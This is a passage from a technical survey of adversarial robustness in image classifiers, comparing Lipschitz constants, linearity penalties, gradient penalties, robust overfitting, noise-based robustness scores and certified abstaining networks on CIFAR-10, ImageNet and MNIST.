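| LLR | 91.4% | 22.1% | 94.7 | 8.6 | 4.5 |
| Robust self-training | 83.9% | 41.8% | 23.8 | 15.9 | 43.5 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.5% | 26.2 | 16.3 | 49.9 |
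| TRADES | 84.5% | 48.6% | 13.1 | 14.5 | 42.7 |

More robust networks generally had smaller constants. The differences were even larger on Restricted ImageNet, a subset of the ImageNet classes, at epsilon 0.005. The constant was about 32,200 for ordinary training, 4,800 for LLR, 890 for gradient regularization, 390 for robust self-training, 290 for adversarial training and 200 for TRADES. On MNIST, it was 67 for an ordinary small network and 9 for an adversarially trained one.

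However, the constant alone does not determine robustness. On CIFAR-10, TRADES with a weaker penalty had a constant of 28.0 and 43.7% accuracy under attack. Gradient regularization had almost the same constant, 28.5, but half the accuracy under attack. Different logit margins could explain this gap. The constant depends on the scale of the scores, so determining how many images are safe also requires the margins.

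The search can also miss the worst point in a ball, so each estimate is a lower bound on the true local constant. Averaging over images then hides the highest values. Even low estimates therefore cannot certify a network.

### Smooth around training images, less so around test images

The last column of the table shows how well the robustness from adversarial training carries over to test images. Training constrained the loss in the balls around the training images, and the network resisted the attack on 93.5% of the training images but on only 43.5% of the test images. Gradient regularization and LLR had much smaller gaps between training and test accuracy under attack, but only because they were not very robust on the training images either.

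The gap was smaller on Restricted ImageNet, at 8.2 points for adversarial training and 5.3 for TRADES with a strong penalty. That data set has larger images and a much smaller epsilon, and either could explain the smaller gap.

Yang and colleagues then added dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units during training and often helps networks to generalise. On SVHN, dropout cut adversarial training's gap under attack from 25.7 to 6.5 points, raised its accuracy under attack from 54.2% to 57.9% and lowered its Lipschitz constant from 16.5 to 11.7. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the accuracy of TRADES under attack from 48.6% to 52.3% and lowered its constant from 13.1 to 8.1, but adversarial training's accuracy under attack stayed at about 43% and its constant rose from 26.2 to 31.6.

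Yang and colleagues concluded that the loss of clean accuracy in robust networks comes from current training methods and is not inevitable. They based part of their argument on the distances between images of different classes. The dropout results only partly support this conclusion, because the gap under attack on CIFAR-10 remained above 26 points for every robust method.

### Local linearity

A loss surface can have low curvature at an image and still bend further away. The linearity error measures the bending across the whole ball. It compares the loss at each point with the prediction of a straight line from the centre:

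ξ = the maximum of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)| over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Under the ℓ∞ norm, the straight line can rise by at most ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁ within the ball, where ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes. The worst-case loss is therefore at most

ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁ + ξ.

If these terms are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the worst-case loss is at most 0.6. This is below ln 2, so the network classifies every point in the ball correctly. This bound depends on the true value of ξ, which is as hard to find as the worst adversarial example. In practice, researchers use gradient steps to search for a large error and may miss the largest one.

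In 2019, Chongli Qin and colleagues proposed LLR, which adds the linearity error to the training objective. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, LLR kept clean accuracy high, but its accuracy under attack was 22.1% on CIFAR-10 and 52.6% on Restricted ImageNet, compared with 43.5% and 82.3% for adversarial training. Its Lipschitz constants were also several times as high as those of adversarial training. Yang and colleagues did not try to get the best performance from each method, so these figures may underrate LLR.

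The linearity error can detect a failure of single-step adversarial training. To save computation, some researchers train on examples from the fast gradient sign method, which takes only one step. This works only while the loss surface is nearly linear. Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, describe a collapse called catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD falls to zero within one pass through the data while accuracy against the single-step attack keeps rising. They found that the linearity error jumped at the moment of the collapse. With TRADES, which uses several attack steps, the error stayed close to zero throughout training.

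One collapsed network scored 78.4% against the single-step attack on CIFAR-10 and 0.0% against PGD and AutoAttack. Li and Yu added a penalty on the linearity error and used a different loss in the attack. Their single-step method then reached 44.3% under AutoAttack after about 45 minutes of training, compared with 43.4% after nine hours for their version of ordinary adversarial training with seven attack steps. These figures show that single-step training need not collapse, but without separate results for the two changes, it is unclear how much the linearity penalty contributed.

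### Penalising the gradient on ImageNet

If the loss surface around an image is nearly linear, an attacker gains little unless the slope is steep. Researchers had long tried to make networks robust by penalising the slope at clean images, usually with poor results on large data sets. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, found that this penalty works much better in networks without ReLUs.

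They trained a Swin Transformer, a modern image network, on ImageNet with the ordinary loss plus a penalty on ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁. The table compares this network with one adversarially trained using three PGD steps. They started both networks from the same kind of pretrained model and tested them with AutoAttack at three values of epsilon.

| Training | Clean | Epsilon 1/255 | Epsilon 2/255 | Epsilon 4/255 |
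|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

At epsilon 4/255, the gradient penalty reached 92% of the accuracy of adversarial training and took about 63% as long to train per batch. The accuracy gap was 4.5 points at this epsilon and 0.4 points at 1/255. This would be expected if the slope at an image describes the nearby surface well and becomes less informative further away. However, the adversarially trained network was trained at 4/255, and one trained at the smaller epsilons might have led by more there.

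The activation function made a large difference with the gradient penalty, but little with adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in a ResNet-50, another image network, with GeLUs, which have a similar shape but no sharp corner. With the gradient penalty, accuracy under AutoAttack was 6.8% for the ReLU version and 30.0% for the GeLU version. With adversarial training, it was 31.6% and 32.6% respectively. A gradient penalty lowers the slope by following the slope's own gradient, but this is not guaranteed to work in a ReLU network, because the slope changes abruptly at the corners. That could explain many of the earlier failures.

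The average size of the gradient was about 3,900 in an ordinary Swin Transformer and 37 in an adversarially trained one. Within the adversarially trained network, it averaged 11 on images where a 10-step PGD attack failed and 76 where the attack succeeded, so the loss surface can be much steeper around some images than others even when the average slope is low.

Small gradients also don't account for all the robustness that training on clean images can produce. In another experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues penalised only the direction of a class score's gradient, so that the gradient concentrated on the edges of objects. The resulting network reached 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, although the penalty didn't directly limit the gradient's size.

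### The weight surface under adversarial training

Adversarial training smooths the input surface, but it seems to make the weight surface harder to descend. In *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020), Liu, Salzmann and colleagues found that the weight surface has higher curvature and more scattered gradients than in ordinary training. When the attacker's limit was large, training had trouble moving away from a poor random starting point, and it ended in sharper minima, where small changes in the weights raise the loss more. The gradients also did not shrink towards zero. This fits the results of Mądry and colleagues, whose smallest networks learned to give every image the same label. Liu and colleagues got better results with a cyclical training schedule that is less sensitive to the learning rate.

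In Feng and Paudice's linear classifier, adversarial training can keep the weights from settling. Suppose an example has one large feature and a great many tiny features, each smaller than the attacker's limit c. An attacker can reverse the tiny features, so the best weights for them are zero. But the worst-case loss has a kink at zero, and a fixed step size makes these weights jump back and forth across it. For any number of training steps above a minimum that depends on c, Feng and Paudice constructed such an example on which the loss was still above a fixed positive value at the end, whatever the step size. The loss can keep rising from time to time forever in adversarial training, whereas it falls steadily after some point in ordinary training of the same kind of classifier.

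This is a worst case, because the example contains more tiny features the longer training lasts. But Feng and Paudice proved that the adversarial loss approaches zero on any fixed data set that a linear classifier can separate robustly.

They also measured sharpness during training. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian with respect to the weights, with the adversarial examples held fixed. It affects the stability of training. If the curvature in some direction is λ and the step size is η, each gradient step multiplies the distance to the minimum in that direction by 1 − ηλ. The distance grows when λ is above 2/η, which is 200 for a step size of 0.01. In ordinary training, sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and then oscillates around it.

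Under adversarial training on CIFAR-10, sharpness also rose at first, but then oscillated and trended down to values well below 2/η. Feng and Paudice saw this in four kinds of network and with several attacks. Small random changes to the data at each step did not produce the decline, so the attack probably causes it, not just the fact that the data keep changing.

These results seem to disagree with those of Liu and colleagues, who reported sharper minima, but the studies measured slightly different things. Feng and Paudice followed sharpness over time and compared it with a threshold set by the step size. They also computed each step from the whole training set and used squared error, whereas adversarial training usually uses random batches and cross-entropy. Their results show that adversarial training does not always end at a sharp minimum, but not how often it does so under the usual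 settings.

### Flat minima and robust overfitting

Robust overfitting occurs when continued adversarial training improves robustness on training images but reduces it on test images. The large gaps that Yang and colleagues measured show that robustness can generalise poorly, but a gap at the end of training does not by itself show that test accuracy was higher earlier. Yang and colleagues cite experiments by Leslie Rice and colleagues, who tried several standard remedies for overfitting and found that only early stopping helped, and only to a degree.

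Many researchers connect this problem with sharp minima. They reason that the loss surface over the weights is slightly different for new images than for training images. A small shift in the surface barely raises the loss at the trained weights if the minimum is flat, but can raise it a lot if the minimum is sharp. Li and Yu report that TRADES and robust self-training flatten the surface implicitly, and other methods do so explicitly with a penalty.

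Li and Yu also tried flooding, which replaces the training loss R with |R − b| + b, so that training pushes R back up when it falls below a chosen level b. Flooding raised their method's accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.3% to 45.8% but lowered its clean accuracy from 79.4% to 78.9%. The gain suggests that driving the training loss towards zero can harm robustness on test images. Flatness is not necessarily the reason, since flooding also changes how confident the network becomes.

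A more general objection to treating sharpness as a cause is that two equally robust networks can differ greatly in sharpness. For example, a tiny network with output w₂·ReLU(w₁x) can be trained to give 1 for the input 1 with the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give zero loss, and the two networks have the same output for every input, so their adversarial examples are identical. Yet the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at a minimum is w₁² + w₂², which is 2 for the first pair of weights and about 100 for the second.

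Flatness may still predict robust generalisation among networks with similar architectures and training, where such rescaling is less of a problem. In the simplest version of the theory, robust overfitting occurs because the minimum gets steadily sharper. Feng and Paudice found that sharpness can fall during adversarial training, which complicates that version but does not refute the theory, because their experiments examined sharpness and not the loss of robustness on test images. As of 2026, sharpness is useful for studying how adversarial training proceeds, but it is a poor substitute for attacking the finished network.

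### How far a smoothness measurement reaches

A smooth loss surface mainly helps someone testing a defence by making simple attacks more informative. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared four attacks on a CIFAR-10 network before and after adversarial fine-tuning, with epsilon 4/255. DeepFool, one of the four, looks for the nearest decision boundary by repeatedly treating the network as linear.

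| Attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

Before fine-tuning, the single-step attack overestimated accuracy by almost 38 points compared with 20-step PGD. After fine-tuning, the difference was about 4 points, and steps 8 to 20 lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. When short and long attacks give such similar accuracy and the surface is smooth, a much stronger gradient-based attack is less likely to exist, although every attack could be missing the same narrow region.

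All of these measurements describe the loss surface near particular images and, like robust accuracy, place no limit on the network's behaviour further away. A ReLU network can have the same slope throughout the ball around one photograph and a very different slope just outside it, where the input crosses into another linear region. A bound on the slope everywhere has to be derived from the network's weights, because no finite set of sampled inputs can establish it.

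## Testing beyond the test images and the trained perturbation

A defended network can do well around the test images but still be fragile around new images of the same kind, such as other photographs of cats. It may also fail on inputs unlike its data, such as washed-out digits, images with larger perturbations or pure noise. More training images of the usual kind should help with the first failure but are less likely to help with the second.

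### New images of the same kind

The simplest check for the first failure is to compare accuracy under attack on training and test images. Yang and colleagues found large gaps on CIFAR-10 but did not test logit pairing. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) included two pairing methods in a benchmark of 229 networks on seven data sets. The table shows its CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18 networks trained at ℓ∞ epsilon 8/255 and attacked with 20 steps of PGD. The training column is the sum of the test accuracy and the gap.

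| Training | Under attack, training images | Under attack, test images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 74.5% | 49.5% | 25.0 |
| TRADES | 69.3% | 53.2% | 16.1 |
| Method labelled ALP | 62.5% | 54.1% | 8.4 |
| Method labelled CLP | 68.7% | 53.3% | 15.3 |

Both pairing methods differ somewhat from the originals by Kannan and colleagues. Their penalties compare the probabilities for an image and its adversarial version, whereas the original penalties compare logits. The method labelled CLP also uses adversarial examples, unlike the original CLP. It adds the pairing penalty to the loss on clean images, while the method labelled ALP adds it to the loss on adversarial images.

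The ALP variant had the smallest gap, mainly because it was less robust on the training images. Its robust accuracy was 12.0 points lower than adversarial training's on the training images and 4.6 points higher on the test images. Under AutoAttack, its lead on the test images shrank to 2.1 points (48.4% compared with 46.3%). Its clean accuracy was 9.9 points lower than adversarial training's.

Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why pairing could narrow the gap. Their upper bound on the gap includes a term linked to robust overfitting. A pairing penalty can reduce this term if it keeps the probabilities for clean and altered images close, but a badly chosen penalty strength can increase it. The proof assumes the network's gradients change smoothly, which is not true of ReLU networks. It also compares upper bounds, so it cannot establish which method has the smaller gap in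 practice.

### Digits with altered contrast

An evaluator can test inputs further from the data by changing an image in a way that would barely matter to a person and then attacking the result. *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (2019) did this with networks adversarially trained on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. The attack scales and shifts the pixel values, then searches for an adversarial perturbation. It had high success rates on both data sets.

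Scaling and shifting replaces each pixel value x with αx + β. For example, with α = 0.7 and β = 0.15, a black background goes from 0 to 0.15 and a white pen stroke from 1 to 0.85. The digit is still easy to read, but MNIST contains few digits on a grey background.

The example also shows how such an attack can get around adversarial training. No pixel has moved by more than 0.15, so the grey digit lies inside the original's epsilon-ball of radius 0.3, and a network that is locally robust at the original must label it correctly. But local robustness at the original does not guarantee correct labels throughout the ball around the grey digit, because part of that ball lies outside the original one. A background pixel at 0.15 in the grey digit can rise to 0.45 within its own ball, but only to 0.30 within the original's.

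Reducing the contrast to 0.7 makes an epsilon of 0.3 more damaging, because the attack can leave the strokes only 0.1 brighter than the background, compared with 0.4 in the original image. Some attacks might then succeed because the image is harder to classify, rather than because of a weakness in the network's training. Scaling epsilon by the same factor, to 0.21, corrects for this. The attack can still reach points outside the original ball, because the background can rise to 0.36.

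*The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* calls these vulnerable regions blind spots. It found that the success of adversarial training depends strongly on the data set and that points far enough from the training data remain open to attack. It also argues that adversarial training is difficult because blind spots are common in high-dimensional data. The grey digits belong to the task but are rare in the data, so adding more ordinary MNIST digits might not protect them. Training on images with varied contrast would address the problem more directly but leave other unusual changes untested.

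### Larger perturbations and other norms

An attacker can also use perturbations not covered in training, either larger ones or ones bounded in a different norm. Local robustness at one epsilon does not guarantee robustness at a larger one, and Kurakin and colleagues had already seen single-step adversarial training fail to protect against perturbation sizes it had not covered.

Robustness in one norm guarantees only limited robustness in another. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation with an ℓ∞ size of 8/255, or about 0.031, can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74. But ℓ∞ robustness at this size guarantees ℓ2 robustness only up to 0.031, because an ℓ2 attacker may use the whole budget on one value. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the attacker can change one value by 0.5, which is 16 times the ℓ∞ limit, or change every value by only 0.009, which is well inside it. Each of these limits allows perturbations that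 the other rules out, so a good score in one norm does not replace testing with an attack in the other.

Evaluators can also replace the attacker with random noise. Zhang and colleagues call this measure probabilistic robustness. For each test image that a network classifies correctly, they draw 100 random perturbations and compute the share that leave the predicted label correct. The last three columns of the table give the average share for uniform noise of three sizes, starting with the trained epsilon of 8/255 and going up.

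| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.08 | Noise up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 76.2% | 47.1% |
| On uniform noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 90.9% | 70.5% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.9% |
| TRADES | 83.3% | 49.0% | 99.6% | 97.7% | 94.6% |
| Method labelled ALP | 74.0% | 48.4% | 99.3% | 96.7% | 93.2% |
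| Method labelled CLP | 81.5% | 49.1% | 99.5% | 97.6% | 94.5% |

Networks trained with adversarial training or either pairing variant evidently resist noise well beyond the trained epsilon. The adversarially trained network also resisted other kinds of noise. With Gaussian noise at 0.12, it kept the correct label 91.5% of the time, compared with 70.5% for a network trained on Gaussian noise and 30.6% for an ordinary one. The results were similar for Laplace noise, which produces extreme values more often. This comparison did not include the pairing methods.

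Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that adversarial training improves resistance to noise "for free" holds only if we exclude the images that a network gets wrong without noise. Multiplying each noise score by clean accuracy gives the share of all test images that a network labels correctly before noise and, on average, after it. At a noise level of 0.03, this share is 92.6% for ordinary training, 83.5% for adversarial training and 73.4% for the ALP variant. At 0.08, training on noise does best, with 85.6%. Adversarial training leads only at the strongest noise level, with 79.5%, against 69.0% for the ALP variant and 44.6% for ordinary training.

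Noise is also a much weaker test than an attack. Suppose a network's logit margin changes linearly with the input and is equally sensitive to all 3,072 values. An attack moves every value in the harmful direction, whereas random changes mostly cancel out. The attack then lowers the margin by √(3 × 3072) = 96 times the standard deviation of the change caused by uniform noise of the same size. Noise at 0.12 is only about four times as strong as noise at the trained epsilon. The good scores at 0.12 therefore don't show that these networks would resist an attack of that size.

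A few researchers now train for the average case directly. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, generate several adversarial examples for each image and weight each one in proportion to exp(−c · loss), where c is a positive constant. If c is 1 and two examples have losses of 1 and 3, their weights are 88% and 12%. The min-max objective would count only the second example. They report consistent gains in probabilistic robustness.

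Their method relies on a lower bound for probabilistic robustness, which follows from the average loss under noise just as the min-max objective's bound on robust accuracy follows from the worst-case loss. Even when noise rarely causes a mistake, every image could still have an adversarial example.

### Uneven protection between images

An average can also hide large differences between images. In *Improved Adversarial Training Through Adaptive Instance-wise Loss Smoothing*, Li and Spratling (2023) measured these differences in an adversarially trained ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. For each training image, they ran 50 steps of PGD at epsilon 8/255 to find a direction, then moved the image in that direction until the network's predicted label changed.

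About 20% of the training images changed label within the trained budget, and about 5% did so within a third of that budget. About half kept their label at twice the budget. About 14% never changed, even at roughly 33 times the budget, where every perturbed pixel value has reached its limit of 0 or 1. Li and Spratling describe this as disordered robustness, because the network still recognised images that a person could hardly make out, sometimes with more confidence than it had in the originals.

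For the images with disordered robustness that Li and Spratling plotted, PGD's perturbation lowered the loss, while a random direction raised it slightly, so PGD had evidently failed to find the most harmful direction. The extreme cases' survival at 33 times the budget therefore shows robustness in only one direction, and an adversarial example could lie much closer to the image in another.

The fragile images are evidence of a failure other than poor generalisation, because the network trained on them. Li and Spratling explain how the training objective allows this. If the loss is roughly linear around each image, the adversarial loss for two images is their clean loss plus a separate penalty for the slope around each one. If both penalties start at 0.5, training can lower the total by changing them to 0.1 and 0.8, which makes the first image more robust and the second less robust. An imperfect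 training attack makes this worse, because it can reward the network for a slope that a better attack would exploit.

To measure unevenness, they recorded how much the attack raised the loss on each training image. As training went on, this rise became larger for the most vulnerable tenth of the images and smaller for the least vulnerable tenth. They then fine-tuned the network with a version of the ALP penalty:

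η · ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖², applied only to the 10% of images in each batch whose loss rose most under attack.

The next table compares this penalty with ordinary adversarial training and two other methods. Adversarial weight perturbation trains the network to withstand small harmful changes to its weights. Robust self-training here adds unlabelled images, using labels assigned by another model.

| Training | Test accuracy under 50-step PGD | Average rise in loss, most vulnerable 10% | Training images with a rise of 1 or more |
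|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 51.8% | 1.53 | 12.4% |
| With weight perturbation | 54.7% | 1.12 | 5.5% |
| With extra images | 57.7% | 1.38 | 10.0% |
| With the selective logit penalty | 56.0% | 0.63 | 0.1% |

The logit penalty almost eliminated the largest rises in loss on the training images. It also raised accuracy under attack on the test images by 4.2 points, so the improvement carried over to new images of the same kind. Stronger penalties lowered clean accuracy. Extra images gave even higher test accuracy but left vulnerability quite uneven, which suggests they help in a different way.

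The scores in the table come from PGD alone, and earlier tests of logit pairing are a good reason to use a stronger attack. Li and Spratling tested their full method with AutoAttack. The method multiplies each image's logit penalty by a factor that depends on its rank in the batch, from 1 for the most vulnerable image to 1/128 for the least vulnerable in a batch of 128. It also perturbs the network's weights when it computes the logits for the adversarial image. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, the method scored 3.1 points higher than adversarial training. This gain is more credible than one measured with PGD alone, but it comes from the logit penalty and weight perturbation combined.

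### Estimates for a whole distribution

All of these scores come from a fixed collection of images. To estimate robustness for a much larger population, an evaluator can draw new inputs from a generative model. Li and colleagues, who proposed describing realistic inputs with a probabilistic program, summarise the result as a cumulative robustness function. For each generated input, let p be the share of its epsilon-ball where the network fails, for instance by changing its label. The function is

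R(t) = the probability that a random input from the program has p ≤ t.

If R(0.01) is 90%, then for 90% of generated inputs, random noise causes a failure at most 1% of the time. Lowering t makes the requirement stricter. At t = 0 it becomes ordinary local robustness, except that it still allows failures at isolated points that random sampling would never hit.

The share p of random perturbations that cause failures may be as small as 10⁻¹⁰, so estimating it by counting failures could take billions of trials. Li and colleagues estimate p from the logits instead.

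1. Draw several hundred inputs from the program, and 200 random perturbations of each.
2. For every perturbed input, subtract the reference class's logit from the largest other logit. The network fails when this difference is above zero.
3. Treat the differences around each input as normally distributed, and calculate how often they would exceed zero. With a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 1, this gives about one failure in a billion.
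4. For a few dozen of the inputs, make a more careful estimate by repeatedly keeping the tenth of the perturbations closest to failure and generating new ones from them. If this takes nine rounds to reach failure, p is about 10⁻⁹.
5. Fit a straight line that relates the logarithms of the two estimates, and use it to correct the estimates for the remaining inputs.

The normal approximation is reasonable in a small ball, because the change in the logits is then roughly a sum of many small contributions from separate pixels. It becomes less accurate as the ball grows.

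Li and colleagues tried the method on a network that recognises handwritten characters from Omniglot, a data set of many alphabets. With 800 generated characters, R(t), the share that passed at tolerance t, was 95.0% for t = 10⁻⁵, 86.4% for 10⁻¹⁰ and 73.5% for 10⁻¹⁵. The calculation took just under two hours on a desktop computer. About a fifth of the characters passed at the first tolerance but not the last. Their failure regions were so small that 100 random perturbations, as in *PRBench*, would almost certainly miss them, though a gradient-based attack might still find them.

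The experiments did not compare an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one or test logit pairing, so these figures cannot show whether either defence improves R(t). An evaluator could use the method to look for poor generalisation to new characters, but would need a different program to study other kinds of input.

GREAT Score, which Li, Chen and Ho published in 2024, also uses a generative model to evaluate global robustness. It gives an input a score of zero if the network misclassifies it before any perturbation. Zhang and colleagues cite this rule to support leaving such images out of their noise scores, but leaving them out can produce a higher average than counting them as zero. A network that misclassifies 20 of 100 images and resists noise on the rest scores 80% if the misclassified images count as zero and 100% if they are excluded.

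The cumulative robustness function, GREAT Score and probabilistic robustness all estimate global robustness under its statistical definition. Even a perfect score would not establish the strict definition, a bound on how much the outputs can change everywhere, or global robustness with abstention. Those conditions cover every pair of nearby inputs, so checking them requires a proof. Of the three estimates, probabilistic robustness in *PRBench* is the narrowest, because it averages over test images and the noise around each one.

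### What a network accepts as a cat

Salvatore and colleagues studied inputs that are not realistic images. They started from random noise and changed the pixels, following the gradient, until a network gave a chosen class a probability above 0.9. By repeating this many times, they sampled the network's perceptual manifold for that class, their term for the set of all images that the network confidently assigns to the class.

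They then measured how many directions the sampled images spread out in. If λ₁, …, λ_D are the variances along the principal directions of the sample, the participation ratio is

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²).

The ratio is an effective dimension. It is 4 for four equal variances but 1.6 for variances of 10, 1, 1 and 1, because one direction dominates. Strictly, the set has 3,072 dimensions for any continuous CIFAR-10 classifier, since a small enough change in any direction keeps the probability above 0.9.

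| Images | Network's accuracy under AutoAttack | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Real CIFAR-10 images of one class | not applicable | about 10 |
| Confident images, ordinary network | 0% | about 3,060 |
| Confident images, a network from fast adversarial training | 43.2% | 1,397 to 3,016, depending on the class |
| Confident images, the most robust networks | above 70% | about 250 on average |

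Among 18 networks, those that were more accurate under attack generally had a lower participation ratio, although none had been trained to lower it. Salvatore and colleagues found the same trend on ImageNet, where the images an ordinary network classified confidently spread over more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for real images of a class.

They call the difference between networks and people exponential misalignment, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. A network would then confidently put an enormous number of images in a class where no person would put them. Even for the most robust networks, most of the sampled images looked like noise, except for a few from classes with unusually low ratios. One network with 71.1% accuracy under attack produced recognisable deer, dogs and horses, classes with ratios of 80, 133 and 140.

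The network from fast adversarial training resisted known attacks on 43% of the test images, yet for some classes the images it classified confidently spread over nearly as many dimensions as an ordinary network's. Training had greatly improved its behaviour near real photographs without making the images it classified confidently resemble them. In the more robust networks, training had also changed behaviour farther from the data, but the images they classified confidently were still far more varied than real ones.

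Salvatore and colleagues propose that this variety causes adversarial examples. If the images a network accepts as cats fill most of the input space, a photograph of a dog is probably close to one of them. In a simplified model, the set of accepted images is a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in the D-dimensional space of images. The perpendicular part of the squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid averages (D − d)/6. In the CIFAR-10 space, this is 470 for an ellipsoid of dimension 250 and 2 for one of dimension 3,060.

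The measured distances followed the same pattern. For the networks with the lowest ratios, the squared distance from random noise to the nearest confident image that the search found was about 600, which is a distance of about 24.5. A perturbation inside the usual epsilon-ball has a length of at most 1.74. For the networks with the highest ratios, the squared distance approached zero. Distances from real images were slightly shorter but strongly correlated with those from noise.

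This is evidence that adversarial training can affect a network far from its training images, as Kannan and colleagues expected. It is weaker evidence about the cause of adversarial examples, because the 18 networks also differ in architecture and training data, either of which could affect both the ratio and the robustness. The ratio is also not independent of the distance. If a search ends close to its random starting point, the sampled images keep almost all the variety of the noise, which makes the ratio high.

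A network that labels noise as a cat can also still meet definitions of robustness that require a constant label, since it may give the same label throughout the surrounding ball. The study measured how far noise must move before the network classifies it confidently, but a much smaller move may be enough to change the label. The results therefore suggest that even very robust networks treat inputs unlike the data in ways that people would not, but they don't show how often small changes alter the labels of such inputs.

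None of the 18 CIFAR-10 networks was trained with ALP, CLP or logit squeezing. Extending the study to these methods would require accounting for the scale of the logits. In a ten-class network whose other nine logits are equal, the leading class needs a margin of ln 81, or about 4.4, to reach a probability of 0.9. Halving all the logits lowers that probability to 0.5 and leaves every label unchanged. Logit squeezing could therefore shrink the set of confident images without moving the decision boundary. The same problem affects the existing comparison to some extent, because robust networks typically give correctly classified CIFAR-10 images a probability of only 60% to 70%, while ordinary networks often give them at least 95%. Setting the threshold relative to each network's confidence on real images would make the comparison fairer.

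## Building and certifying a globally robust classifier

Global robustness is a condition on every pair of nearby inputs, so certifying it requires a proof. An upper bound on the network's global Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the logits can change anywhere in the input space, can provide one. Adversarial training and logit pairing don't control this bound directly, so researchers who want global robustness build the bound into the network.

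### From a logit margin to a guaranteed radius

Suppose every logit has a Lipschitz constant of at most L. If the input moves a distance r, each logit can rise or fall by at most L·r. In the worst case, the largest logit falls by that amount while a rival rises by the same amount, so a margin of m shrinks to m − 2L·r. The label therefore stays the same whenever

r < m / (2L).

For example, let the logits be (4, 1, 0) and L be 10. The margin is 3, so the guaranteed radius is 3/20 = 0.15. At a distance of 0.1, the first logit is at least 3 and the second is at most 2, so the label stays the same. At a distance of 0.2, the first logit could be as low as 2 and the second as high as 3, so the guarantee no longer applies, although the label may well not change.

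The formula changes slightly if L bounds the change in the whole logit vector rather than in each logit separately. *Lipschitz Thinking*, by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), uses this version. Under the ℓ2 norm, moving the logit vector by L·r reduces the margin by at most √2·L·r, so the radius is m/(√2·L). *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives a version for any ℓp norm. Directly bounding the change in the difference between two logits can give a still larger radius, because the two rarely move in opposite directions at their maximum rates.

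Scaling the logits does not change the radius, because dividing them all by ten divides both m and L by ten. Logit squeezing therefore cannot enlarge the radius just by making the logits smaller. To enlarge it, training has to increase the margin relative to the slope.

### Bounding the slope everywhere

The certificate needs an upper bound on L, but searching for steep places, as Yang and colleagues did around test images, gives only a lower bound. The usual way to get an upper bound is to bound each layer and multiply the bounds. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W can lengthen the difference between two inputs by a factor of at most the spectral norm of W, which is the most W can stretch any vector. A ReLU never lengthens a difference, so the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of the whole network is at most the product of the layers' spectral norms.

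The product of the layers' spectral norms can be far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. Suppose one layer multiplies two values by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Each layer has a spectral norm of 10, so the bound is 100. But each layer shrinks the value that the other stretches, so the true constant is 1.

The bound also grows quickly with depth. Eight layers with a spectral norm of 7.7 each give a product of about 12 million. Leino and colleagues computed a bound of that size for an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with eight weight layers. With that bound, certifying an image at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or 0.141, would require a logit margin of at least 1.7 million.

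### A network that can decline to answer

To get a useful bound, Leino and colleagues made it part of the network's output and trained the network with it. Their network processes an input as follows.

1. Compute the ordinary logits y₁, …, y_K and find the largest, y_j.
2. For every other class i, compute y_i + (K_i + K_j)·ε, where K_i and K_j are upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants of the two logits.
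3. Use the largest of these values as the logit of an extra class, "no answer".
4. Output the class with the largest logit, including the extra class.

For the earlier logits (4, 1, 0), with every constant equal to 10 and ε equal to 0.141, the "no answer" logit is 1 + 20 × 0.141 = 3.82. This is below 4, so the network answers with the first class. With logits of (3.5, 1, 0), it would decline to answer, even though the first class still leads the second by 2.5.

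For every possible input, including noise, if the network outputs a class instead of abstaining, the underlying classifier is locally robust at that input with radius ε. By the midpoint argument, two inputs that receive different classes are therefore more than 2ε apart. A network that certifies an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 is thus globally robust with abstention at 72/255.

Training differs only slightly from the usual procedure. The training labels never include "no answer", so the cross-entropy loss penalises declining as well as choosing a wrong class. Training can reduce this loss by increasing the network's margins or lowering the spectral norms of its layers. Adversarial training can miss the worst point in the ball, but the "no answer" logit allows for the largest change that the Lipschitz bound permits. The loss therefore always accounts for the worst point, though it may overstate that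 point's effect.

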